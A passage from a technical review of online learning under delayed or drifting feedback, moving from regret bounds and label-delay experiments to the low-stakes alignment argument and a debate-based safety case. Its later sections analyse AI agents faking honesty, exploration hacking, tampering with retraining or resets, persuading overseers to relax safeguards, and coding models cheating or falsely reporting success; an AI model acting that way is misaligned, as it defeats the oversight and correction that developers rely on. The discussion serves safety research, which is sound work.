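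An expensive source of information is enough to avoid this result. Suppose the suppliers differ less sharply, and the factory can pay 1 for a test that gives a noisy comparison of the two. After n tests it may still misjudge the difference by about 1/√n, so over T rounds the regret is of order

n + T/√n.

The best n and the resulting regret are both of order T^(2/3). In general, partial monitoring problems with finitely many options and outcomes fall into four classes, according to whether their worst-case regret is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T, up to logarithmic factors.

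The best supplier may also change every L rounds. Even a factory that knows when this happens has to repeat the tests, and if the results take d rounds to arrive, it has to guess in the meantime. Ignoring constants, the average regret stays below ε only if

d < εL − L^(2/3).

For changes every 10,000 rounds and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 540 rounds. Without an informative test, the factory can't meet the tolerance, however short the delay.

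Feedback can also be informative but biased. If only the staff who sit near the radiators answer the comfort survey, the learner will find the best temperature for them. Let b be the largest difference between the loss in the reports and the true loss. This error can affect both the learner's decision and the comparator's, so it can add up to 2b to the average regret. The safe limit for adversarial losses then becomes

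d ≤ (ε − 2b)² / (256G²Rv).

With a tolerance of 0.1, a bias of 0.03 reduces the safe delay in the running example from 39 rounds to 6. If the bias is 0.05 or more, the formula gives no safe delay, and collecting more reports doesn't help because they all have the same bias.

Arora's 2026 result similarly makes explicit the requirement that if two possible models of the world differ in a way that affects the game, the learner's next few observations must reflect the difference with at least a fixed strength. This excludes games where learning the dynamics would take exponentially many observations.

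### Traps

A trap is a state that the learner can enter but never leave. Suppose a machine has two buttons that the learner can't tell apart before pressing one. One makes the machine run with no loss as long as the learner keeps pressing it. The other breaks the machine permanently, causing a loss of 1 in that round and every later one. The learner can also press neither button, for a loss of 1/2 per round.

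If the learner waits until round k to press a button, it loses (k − 1)/2 before then. After that, it has an even chance of losing 1 in each of the remaining T − k + 1 rounds. Its expected loss is

(k − 1)/2 + (T − k + 1)/2 = T/2.

The result is the same for every k, and also if the learner never presses a button. Someone who knew the right button would lose nothing, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below half a unit per round. The feedback in this example is immediate and completely accurate. The impossibility proof of Arora and colleagues also relies on a trap, in which the learner's first decision fixes all later losses.

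The tolerable-delay formulas fail here because they count a mistake as costing at most 2GR per round, and only until feedback corrects it. In a trap the cost continues for the rest of the game. The relevant quantity is then the chance of an irreversible mistake, which must be small enough for the whole game. If each round carries a chance h of falling into a trap that costs 1 per round from then on, the expected average loss is about hT/2 when hT is small. To stay within ε, the learner needs

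h ≤ 2ε/T.

For a tolerance of 0.1 and a million rounds, h can be at most one in five million. A longer game lowers this limit, whereas in the earlier bounds it made a given tolerance easier to meet.

Delay matters again if the harm is reversible at first. Suppose the office pipes burst after k days without heating. If the learner turns the heating off by mistake, the report about the first day arrives at the end of day d, and the learner can restore the heating on day d + 1. The pipes survive only if d is less than k. This limit applies to every report, so a short average delay isn't enough. In AI alignment, the low-stakes assumption similarly requires that no small number of decisions can do irreparable harm.

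If losses depend on only the last m decisions, the learner can escape the effects of any mistake within m rounds, so no mistake can trap it permanently. Arora and colleagues compare this limit on memory to earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter, who showed that learning is possible in the long run when the environment allows rapid recovery from mistakes.

### Trusted advisers and safe defaults

If mistakes can be permanent, the learner needs a safe source of information, such as an adviser who can take over a decision. For example, each time the learner asks, the adviser might press the right button with probability 1% and otherwise leave the machine alone. The learner asks until the adviser presses a button, then keeps pressing that button. On average it waits 99 rounds at a loss of 1/2 each, so its expected regret is about 50 however long the game lasts. Delayed feedback does no harm, because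 the learner can copy the adviser's choice immediately.

This guarantee depends on the adviser. If the adviser never presses a button, the learner doesn't find out which one is safe. If 1% of the adviser's presses are wrong, copying the first press has an expected regret of about 0.01 per round, so total expected regret again grows in proportion to T. The adviser must also be available before the learner acts, because later advice can't undo an irreversible decision.

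A less demanding approach is to give the learner a trusted default policy and require only that it do no worse than that policy. The comparison should include the options left for anyone who takes over later. Otherwise, the learner could meet the requirement by using up something valuable that the default would have preserved. Leaving both buttons alone meets the requirement, but it does half a unit worse per round than pressing the right button. The approach also assumes that the default is safe, which doing nothing is not if an office needs heating in winter.

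Drift weakens both remedies. If the two buttons can swap roles without warning, a press that was safe yesterday may break the machine today. The learner would then have to ask the adviser before every press, and the adviser would have to notice each swap immediately. A default policy that was safe at first can become dangerous in the same way.

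## Experiments with late labels on changing data

The regret bounds cover worst cases, mostly with convex losses. Experiments show how late labels affect trained models, including neural networks, on data that no adversary has chosen. Accuracy usually falls as the delay grows, but how much it falls varies greatly between datasets. In most of these experiments, the researchers already have every label and simulate the delay by withholding each one for a set time.

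### Four streams of images

Continual learning is the study of models that keep training as new data arrive. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a standard image classifier on four image collections arranged in time order. At each step, the model classified a new batch of 64 or 128 images, then received the correct labels for an earlier batch and trained on them together with stored older examples. The labels arrived 10, 50 or 100 steps late. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost at each delay compared with immediate labels.

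| Images | Task | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC: 39 million photos, 2007–2014 | Which of 712 regions | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| CGLM: 430,000 photos | Which of 10,788 landmarks | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| FMoW: 14,696 satellite images, 2002–2017 | Type of land | 2.5–2.8 | 3.2–5.2 | 4.4–7.4 |
| Yearbook: 33,431 school portraits, 1930–2013 | Male or female | 5 | 20.5 | 34 |

The FMoW figures are ranges because the paper gives conflicting values. Accuracy on CLOC was only 20.2% with immediate labels, and a delay of 100 steps reduced it by more than two fifths.

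On CLOC and CGLM, the first ten steps of delay caused more than half of the drop in performance. One likely reason is that pictures of the same place tend to arrive in bursts. A model with immediate labels can score well by repeating labels that were common a moment ago, and even a short delay removes that advantage. Some of the drop therefore comes from fast changes in which labels are common, rather than slow changes in what the places look like.

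The school portraits show a slower change. Around 1970, many male students began to wear afros or long hair, and every model became less accurate, including the one with immediate labels. That model recovered quickly, but recovery took longer as the delay increased. A delay of 10 steps corresponds to about three years of portraits, and a delay of 100 steps to about 34 years.

### More computation and unlabelled data

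Csaba and colleagues also varied the number of training updates per step from one to eight. On CLOC with labels 100 steps late, the extra updates barely improved accuracy. On CGLM, they raised accuracy about as much as they did with immediate labels, but the model trained on delayed labels remained less accurate. Extra updates can help a model learn more from old labels, but they can't supply information missing from those labels.

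The new images arrive on time, so a model could learn from them before their labels come. Csaba and colleagues tried a dozen existing methods for doing this. Some train the model on its own guesses, and others adapt it to the look of the newest images. Given equal computation, they did no better than ordinary training on the late labels, apart from small gains on the school portraits. Many of these methods need two updates where ordinary training needs one, and using the second update on old labelled images helped more.

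A simpler method, Importance Weighted Memory Sampling, worked better. The model guesses the label of each new image, finds the most similar stored examples with that label, and trains on them instead of the latest labelled batch. This recovered 87% to 100% of the lost accuracy on CGLM and 16% to 33% on CLOC, but almost none on the school portraits, because the stored examples could not include fashions that had not yet been labelled. On CGLM, even replacing the latest labelled batch with randomly chosen older examples improved accuracy, because the model had been overfitting to that batch, which was already out of date.

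Wang, You and colleagues (2026) return to learning from unlabelled data in *DT-GOL*. They consider a case where labels arrive 500 steps late and the data change at step 5,000. For the next 500 steps, every label the model receives describes the old data, and training on it may make the model worse. Their method guesses labels for new cases from similar labelled ones and records each guess as a probability. One model learns only from true labels, and a second also learns from the guesses. They report that the method significantly outperforms earlier ones, especially when the data drift.

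Such methods depend on the change being visible in the inputs, because input changes are the only drift that a system can detect without labels (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, 2026). For example, if a kind of payment that used to be genuine becomes a common form of fraud, the unlabelled payments may look the same as before.

### How far each change moves the target

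Accuracy also falls on data other than images. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Parreira and Prati, 2026) reports that measured performance fell as delays grew, across eleven datasets and seven delay levels.

To find out which changes make delay harmful, Awad and Sengar tested 15 classifiers on synthetic streams of 100,000 cases. In each stream, one concept replaced another at the midpoint, either at once or over 10,000 cases. Labels came 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 cases late. Nearly every classifier performed worse as the delay grew, but whether the change was sudden or gradual made no clear difference.

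The bound of GdP for exact but late reports suggests why. It depends on the total distance the target moves, P, and not on how suddenly, because a gradual change causes smaller errors for longer. The ratio of delay to transition length, around which Awad and Sengar organized these experiments, is therefore a poor predictor of the total loss from a single change.

In their real streams, the number of changes was also a poor predictor of how much delay lowers scores. A standard drift detector found 74 changes in a stream of insect data and 45 in a stream of forest data. When labels were late by 1% of the stream's length, several methods lost more than half of their score on the forest data, while scores on the insect data barely changed. Awad and Sengar conclude that the effect depends on how far each change moves the boundary between the classes, although their detector did not measure this.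 Scores on a third stream, of electricity data, followed the same pattern as those on the photographs. They dropped sharply at a delay of about 45 cases and then levelled off, because neighbouring cases resemble each other and even a short delay removes the benefit of that resemblance.

The models could also revise their predictions while they waited for the true labels. On the synthetic streams, these revisions removed almost all of the effect of delay, because the last one came at most 100 labels before the true label. But revising improves only the final prediction, so it doesn't help if someone has already acted on an earlier one.

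### Quick and slow labels in fraud detection

Payment fraud detection has two kinds of real delay. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and quickly learn whether the payments were fraudulent, but they can check only a small number of cards each day. For all other payments, the bank waits for customers to dispute a charge. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank counts it as genuine.

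Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), modelled this process with more than 75 million real card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They used simplified delays, in which investigators checked 100 cards per day and all the remaining labels arrived after exactly 7 days, or 15 days in a second set of experiments.

The investigators' labels are recent but unrepresentative, since they cover only cards that the system already suspected. They are also so few that the late labels would outweigh them in a single model. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the quick labels and another on the late labels, and averaged their estimates. The combination found more frauds among the 100 checked cards than a single model trained on all the labels. The late labels were still needed because the quick-label model alone ranked ordinary transactions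 poorly. A standard correction for unrepresentative samples made the quick-label model's alerts less precise, because it gave the least weight to the transactions most likely to be fraudulent.

To test adaptation, the researchers created an abrupt change by joining transactions from two separate months. After the change, the share of frauds among the checked cards fell by 12.5% for a model with late labels only and by 7.7% for the combination. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) kept the same pair of models and treated the quick labels as very important for following drift.

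Later work used delays closer to those a bank experiences. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, studied about 6.5 million bank accounts that customers had added as recipients of transfers. The bank identified most fraudulent accounts within a few days and after 30 days labelled all remaining accounts genuine. The best model retrained in batches outperformed the best continuously updated one in all eight months of the test, even though it waited a month for a complete set of labels while the other learned from each fraud as soon as it was known.

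The amount of data mattered more than its freshness. There were only about 540 frauds per month, roughly 0.1% of about 540,000 new accounts. Retraining on the last three months of labels instead of one raised the best model's average score by 22%. A model trained once on three months of data and never updated also did better on average than one retrained every month on the latest month alone. The theory of drifting concepts describes the same trade-off between the amount of data and its freshness in the choice of a window.

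### How often to retrain

A model retrained every m rounds uses information up to m rounds old, even if labels are immediate. The interval between retrainings is therefore a delay that the operator chooses. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how long this interval can be in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*. They assume immediate labels throughout, and their first case has a fixed distribution, so retraining in that case only lets the model use more data.

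When the data do not drift, very few retrainings are enough. If more data never increase the expected error, a model that retrains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds has at most twice the total expected loss of one that retrains every round. Over 10,000 rounds this takes 14 retrainings. If the error falls as 1/√t, three retrainings are enough for the same rate, after about 140, 1,600 and 5,400 rounds. Sima and colleagues tried this second schedule on images of handwritten digits, and it led to three to four times as many errors as updating the model after every image. The images were shuffled, so their only experiment has no drift.

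The theory then allows the data distribution to change. For abrupt changes, the algorithm monitors its errors and restarts when they exceed what a fixed distribution would plausibly produce. For gradual drift, let γ be the most that the distribution can change per round, measured by the largest change in the probability of any event. With order γ^(1/3) T retrainings over T rounds, the average error is of order γ^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best upper bound that Sima and colleagues cite for retraining every round. If γ is one millionth, the model retrains about once every 100 rounds and its error is about 0.01, ignoring constants. If the drift is eight times slower, the interval between retrainings doubles.

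The argument also gives a rough limit on how late labels can arrive. As with drifting concepts, a delay of d rounds adds error proportional to d, here at most dγ. In the example, labels could come 10,000 rounds late before the delay added as much error as the model already had.

Choosing a schedule without knowing the environment is harder. Sima and colleagues prove that with a budget of two retrainings, no rule that uses only the model's own errors can come close to the best schedule in every environment. They also cite rules by Regol et al. (2025) and Zanotti (2025) that trigger retraining based on uncertainty or cost, but these don't establish how few retrainings would be enough.

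### Measured and predicted scaling

In the worst-case bounds, error grows with the square root of the product of delay and drift, while the bounds for exact reports or random labelled cases contain a term proportional to that product. The image experiments allow a rough comparison for delay. Going from 10 to 100 steps would multiply the accuracy loss relative to immediate labels by 10 if the loss were proportional to delay, and by about 3.9 if error followed the square root. The measured factors are 1.9 for CLOC, 1.2 for CGLM, between 1.8 and 3.0 for FMoW, and 6.8 for Yearbook.

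Yearbook comes closest to a linear relation between delay and lost accuracy, but part of this comes from the start of the stream. The stream has only about 300 steps, so with a delay of 100 the model guesses for the first third, before any labels arrive. If guessing lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, this initial period accounts for about 13 of the 34 points lost, and its contribution grows in exact proportion to the delay.

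On the other three datasets, the loss grew more slowly with delay than either formula. This is consistent with the theory, since an upper bound allows smaller losses and accuracy can't fall much below the level of guessing. But it changes how much an operator gains from faster labels. If the loss followed the square root of the delay, halving the delay from 100 steps to 50 would reduce it by about 29%. The same change recovered 13% of the lost accuracy on CLOC and 5% on CGLM. Most of the benefit on these datasets came only when the delay fell below ten steps.

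Evidence on the effect of the drift rate is weaker. In addition to the bank data, Amekoe and colleagues used five synthetic streams of a million cases and nine levels of simulated delay, with means of up to 70,000 cases. As expected, delay reduced performance only slightly on the streams where the concept changed little and more on the others, but the streams also differed in their tasks and features. Awad and Sengar varied the delay and the abruptness of the change, but not its size. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues increased the delay from 7 days to 15, but also doubled the number of days of investigators' labels used for training, and the share of frauds among the checked cards rose.

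None of the studies reviewed here varies delay and drift rate independently on the same task, so none tests whether loss depends on their product. The bank's records, which include observed delays, can't test this either because they contain only one pattern of delay. A direct test would run one synthetic task at several drift rates and delays, and check whether halving the drift rate while doubling the delay leaves the loss unchanged.

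## Retraining delay in the low-stakes alignment argument

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that part of this problem becomes much easier if any small group of the system's decisions matters little. Developers could then tolerate some mistakes, keep retraining the system, and rely on something like a regret bound to limit the total harm. That harm depends on the retraining delay, which is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect.

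### From one decision to the total harm

The argument has four premises.

1. Any small number of decisions can do only a little damage. In particular, AI systems can't quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.
2. Developers have a good objective, which scores each decision by its real effect, including its effect on the future.
3. Developers keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces, so new kinds of situation soon enter the training data.
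4. Training can find a model nearly as good as an aligned one, meaning a model of similar ability that does what the developers intend.

If all four hold, a change in circumstances may make the system behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up. Developers don't have to foresee every situation before they deploy the system.

Christiano's formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can change total utility, assuming the system behaves well from then on. The second, k, is the delay before retraining, so the system that makes decision t + k has learned from all the data up to decision t. This k is the same as the delay d in the regret bounds, and k = 1 is prompt feedback. The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al.,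 2025) restates the definition of a low-stakes setting as one where ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. The goal is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve.

The losses from separate decisions can be added up because each is measured assuming the system behaves well from then on. Suppose an aligned system would achieve a total utility of 100. If the real system makes the first decision and an aligned one makes the rest, the total is 97, so the first decision lost 3. If the real system makes the first two decisions, the total is 95, so the second lost 2. If we continue until the real system makes every decision, the losses sum to exactly the total shortfall.

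This way of scoring decisions avoids a failure of static regret. On the news site where misleading headlines destroy trust, a misleading headline lowers today's loss by 0.2 but raises tomorrow's by 0.8. The misleading headline is better by each day's loss alone, and the honest one is better by Christiano's score only because that score includes the later effects. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the score exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge, and settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation.

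Traps make ρ very large. For the machine that breaks forever after one wrong button press, that press can add a loss of 1 in every later round, so ρ is about T. The bound ρk√T is then larger than the worst possible loss, so it gives no useful guarantee.

### The cost of slower retraining

Christiano's target grows in proportion to k. For a fixed comparator and convex losses, the delay theorems give a lower rate, of order

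ρ√(kT).

With k = 100 and a million decisions, this is 10,000ρ instead of 100,000ρ, ignoring constants. These are 1% and 10% of the 1,000,000ρ total that would result if every decision were as bad as possible.

The rotating-copies method of Joulani and colleagues achieves this rate, which is the best possible in the worst case. The rate also applies if developers retrain only once every k decisions, since each batch then counts as one round.

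As before, k can be the average of delays that vary and aren't known in advance. This is useful because real delays are long and uneven. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports that industrial retraining pipelines take hours to days. It also reports that when delays were long, retraining on a fixed schedule was more robust than retraining in response to signs of drift.

Dividing the bound by T gives an average gap of ρ√(k/T). Since T/k is the number of retrainings, n, the average gap is

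ρ/√n.

Bringing it down to a tenth of ρ takes about 100 retrainings, whether the system makes a thousand or a million decisions between them. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual practice for large language models. Developers freeze a model before release, collect feedback while people use it, and later train and evaluate a new version. If each cycle took three months, 100 retrainings would take 25 years. The figure of 100 is for the worst case, in which the system may learn no more from a whole batch of decisions than from one. It usually learns much more from ordinary data.

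Faster AI systems also make k larger, because k counts decisions, not hours. Suppose a system becomes 100 times as fast while people take as long as before to check its work. Both k and T are 100 times larger for the same period. The average gap stays the same, but the total gap and the possible damage before retraining, ρk, both grow a hundredfold unless each decision matters less.

### An aligned model that keeps changing

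These bounds assume that the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed. If it moves at a constant rate, the joint bound for delay and drift applies. The table shows the average gap per decision, ignoring constants, when k = 100 and the comparison model moves one millionth of the radius R per decision.

| Decisions | Fixed comparator | Moving comparator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01ρ | 0.014ρ |
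| 100 million | 0.001ρ | 0.01ρ |
| 10 billion | 0.0001ρ | 0.01ρ |

With a moving comparator, the guaranteed total gap grows in proportion to T, so Christiano's conclusion that the gap per decision eventually becomes small if developers deploy the system for long enough no longer follows. The matching lower bound shows that a better algorithm wouldn't restore this conclusion in the worst case. A gap of 0.01ρ per decision may still be acceptable if each decision also creates value, but deploying the system for longer doesn't reduce it. Halving the gap requires retraining four times as fast or a comparator that moves a quarter as fast.

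However, the comparator can stay fixed even when circumstances change. It is a model, a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and one rule can give different outputs for different inputs. For example, a rule that sets the office thermostat according to the weather may be right all year, although the ideal temperature changes daily. The comparator has to move only if the right response to the same input changes, as when someone discovers a security flaw in a standard piece of code, or if the aligned model has to keep up with a system whose abilities are growing.

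One of Christiano's two replies to the problem of growing abilities is that similar methods can bound regret against the best transformed version of the system itself. For a coding assistant, the comparator could be the same assistant without its habit of hiding failed tests. The comparator improves whenever the assistant does, but the correction stays the same, so the improvement doesn't count as drift. This is a good answer to change within the system, but it doesn't cover outside events that alter which correction is right. Christiano also doesn't derive a rate for it with delayed retraining.

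The other reply is to compare every version of the system with the most capable aligned model at the end of training. That comparator is fixed, so its path length is zero. Christiano expects this standard to be somewhat harder to meet, which is plausible because early versions are much less capable than the final one. The reply also requires training to end, because if developers keep improving a system indefinitely, they have no final model to use as the standard.

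### Neural networks and the comparison class

The √T regret bound for gradient descent requires a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Christiano argues that if training can't find the best model, this limits aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find. He describes the argument for a regret bound relative to that model as heuristic and would reconsider if experiments contradicted it.

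A regret bound can exist without convexity, but it is hard to find one for a method that people can run. Hedge could treat every possible setting of a network's parameters as a separate expert, and its guarantee would hold whatever the shape of the losses. But its regret depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, and that logarithm is about 11 billion for a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each. With k = 100, reducing the average gap to a tenth of ρ would take about 200 trillion decisions, and no computer could keep track of all the experts.

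The quasar-convex losses of Lara and Vega, which can be non-convex, are a partial answer, but a neural network's loss need not be quasar-convex. Lara and Vega also point out that the sum of two such losses can have more than one minimizer even if each has only one, so there may be no single best model over a long period.

In June 2026, Sequent, a nonprofit alignment organization founded partly by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, said that some reinforcement learning algorithms have guarantees that unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably rare with enough training and data, but that neural networks do not. Sequent plans to prove guarantees that depend on assumptions about the training process, but not to prove that those assumptions hold for neural networks. Christiano's step from convex losses to neural networks therefore remains a conjecture.

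A further objection is that the comparison class may contain no good model. Regret measures the system against other models that training could have produced. If all of them would deceive their users in some situation, a system that does the same has zero regret.

Defenders of the argument reply that the class must contain a model that does well in the situations that arise, not in every possible one. Christiano adds that any satisfactory alignment method must explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one of similar ability. If a system can do something impressive, its developers might be able to show that doing it safely requires only subtasks of similar difficulty. The regret bound doesn't show that there is a good model their training method can find, so developers need separate evidence for that.

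The regret bound limits only the average regret over the whole run. If a system's regret so far is 1,000 below its bound, it could get the next 1,000 decisions completely wrong without exceeding the bound. Over a long enough run, these mistakes hardly affect the average, but they matter if together they can do serious harm.

### Online training in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how developers might use Christiano's argument in a safety case. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, working in an offline data centre. Developers send the agent a question, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre.

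Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a model that imitates human judges decides which one wins. Developers hope a capable opponent will expose errors that people would miss, making honesty the winning strategy. If this works, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases by the end of training.

The error rate might rise once the agent is in use, because it meets new situations or because it only pretended to be honest during training. Buhl and colleagues claim that online training will keep the rate from rising above a somewhat higher level, ε. Developers use debate to evaluate every action and retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. The evidence for this claim should show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

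Buhl and colleagues don't calculate how frequent is enough. A rough limit follows if the error rate can rise by at most δ per step and each retraining brings it back to ε′:

k ≤ (ε − ε′)/δ.

If ε′ = 1%, ε = 2% and the rise per step is at most δ = 1/100,000, developers could wait 1,000 steps between updates. An agent that had only pretended to be honest could exceed any such δ, because its behaviour could change all at once.

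In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give a version of Christiano's bound for an imperfect objective, which is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term covers errors that the training reward doesn't catch, so retraining never removes them. This term grows in proportion to T even if the comparator is fixed. With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, it exceeds the first term after 100 million decisions. If the first term is replaced by the sharper delay rate, ρ√(kT), this happens after one million decisions. From then on, faster retraining helps less than a more accurate reward.

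Recent findings cast doubt on how small ε′ can be. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judges. Debaters can also win with obfuscated arguments, which are false but so complicated that neither side can locate the flaw. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that a new form of debate would avoid this problem. But in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch and co-founder of Sequent, said that the field still has no good solution.

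Retraining can cause the drift it is supposed to prevent. In one of Oxford AIGI's scenarios, a coding assistant learns continuously from whether users are satisfied. Most people who object when it refuses a request have legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less, including when the request is dangerous. More frequent updates would speed this up. Debate uses a different reward, but a consistent bias in its judges could have a similar effect.

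New kinds of questions can also lengthen the delay. In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the sketch, one reader worried that AI could raise questions people had never considered, which may take slow philosophical reflection to answer well. Irving broadly agreed, and suggested forms of debate that report uncertainty when questions are too unlike those people usually judge correctly. This avoids training on bad answers, but the system may then be unable to help with the questions where advice matters most.

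### How many bad actions it takes

A low error rate makes the agent safe only if a few errors can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues use Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They assume conservatively that every error has the worst effect available, as if the agent had planned it. They must then show that the agent can't take Z bad actions in one run. To sabotage research, for example, the agent would have to get a false paper past a separately trained checking model, and developers would accept a paper only if it passed several debates in a row.

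Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is 30. The expected number of bad actions is 10. If errors are independent, 30 or more occur in only about one run in four million. But the average error rate is also 0.1% if every action is bad in one run out of 1,000 and none is bad in the others. The chance of reaching Z is then one in 1,000, about 4,000 times higher.

An agent that suddenly starts to misbehave can take up to k bad actions before the next update. To protect against this, k must be smaller than Z, and the update must reliably stop the misbehaviour. With Z = 30, the 1,000-step interval from the gradual-drift formula would be far too long.

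The sketch gives several reasons the count could fail. Online training might make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to do harm. Subtle errors could accumulate over many runs. Resetting the data centre should prevent runs from coordinating, but the agent might interfere with the reset, or different runs might act alike because they use the same model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that shared weights, training methods and data may make AI agents' research errors more correlated than those of human researchers.

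Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. In the online discussion, Buhl, who posts as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim is its weakest part. She said the sketch puts too little emphasis on the chance that the safeguards won't stay in place, because the agent might persuade people to relax them or tamper with the online training. If the agent blocked updates altogether, k would have no limit.

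The sketch also depends on the agent exploring honestly during training. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never point out a particular kind of flaw, and retraining would then have nothing to correct. Buhl and colleagues list ideas for detecting this but don't yet know how to rule it out. Another reader objected that a complete solution would have to make an AI reveal anything it knows that people can verify, which may be almost as hard as alignment.

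### Acts that cannot be undone

Critics of Christiano's argument object that later correction cannot help after a catastrophe, which is by definition irrecoverable. On this view, online training is no safer than training for longer and then deploying. A misaligned system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to disable its own updates.

Christiano replies that the low-stakes assumption is meant for one part of the problem, and that solving this part would be progress even though handling catastrophes would remain. The assumption concerns the environment, not the system's motives, so researchers can't satisfy it by supposing that the system means well. Alignment is also not easy under this assumption. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, AI could still make things steadily worse if people didn't understand the steps.

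Buhl and colleagues add that some important uses of AI may be low-stakes, such as alignment research by early systems under careful containment. For high-stakes uses, they suggest applying the same checks to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. The agent would generate many candidates, and debate would help reject the bad ones. Correction would then come before the harm, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

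The 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which shares three authors with the earlier sketch, casts doubt on whether alignment research is a low-stakes use. In most fields, later experiments or failures in practice reveal mistakes, but in alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, similarly stresses the shortage of tasks where researchers can safely try something and learn from the outcome.

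Errors may also be most common where they are hardest to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. These results suggest that an average over mostly easy tasks could hide much higher error rates on hard ones, though they don't measure error rates for ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must perform reliably on hard-to-judge tasks the first time. If a research result determines whether a dangerous system is deployed, ρ is large for that one decision, and even immediate retraining can't make ρk small.

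## A proxy optimizer corrected at intervals

Christiano's argument assumes that developers can score each decision by its real effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when the score leaves out some of what people value. In one version of their model, a person corrects the score at fixed intervals, and the machine does good as long as its speed multiplied by the time between corrections is small enough.

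### An objective with missing parts

In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A machine changes the attributes over time to increase a proxy that covers fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

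The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. A machine that maximizes a proxy with two of the attributes ends with 7.07 for each of those and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. Even a proxy with three of the four attributes gives a total of only 17.3. Optimization can still help at first if the attributes in the proxy start out low.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resources on the proxy. This may be harmless if the minimum is acceptable. The harm becomes arbitrarily large under two conditions:

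- For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, if the machine pursues an incomplete proxy to its limit, switching to another incomplete proxy or a different optimization method doesn't help. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each further gain in an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources, until the trade is no longer worth making. The recommender's losses stop at a total of 14.1 because pushing an attribute below zero would free no more attention.

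### Resetting the proxy

In the interactive version, the person looks at the state of the world at fixed intervals and can then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off.

This alone guarantees nothing, because a machine could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The best worst-case policy is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, changes no attribute more, and changes at least one attribute less. An efficient machine can still reduce diversity, but only if that allows more revenue or engagement.

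The person's choice of proxy depends on the sensitivity of each attribute, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

where s_i is the level of the attribute, U is utility and C is resource use. Suppose the proxy can cover J attributes. Theorem 3 tells the person to include the J most sensitive ones and value them as they do in the current state. Around that state there is then a neighborhood in which every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

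In the proof, a small move shifts resources from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones, and the gain is proportional to the size of the move. Sensitivities also change during the move, but the error from ignoring this grows only with the square of its size. The gain therefore exceeds the error when the move is small enough.

Proposition 4 turns the size of the neighborhood into a time limit. If the neighborhood contains every state within a distance r of the current one, utility is sure to improve over the interval when

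speed × time between resets < r.

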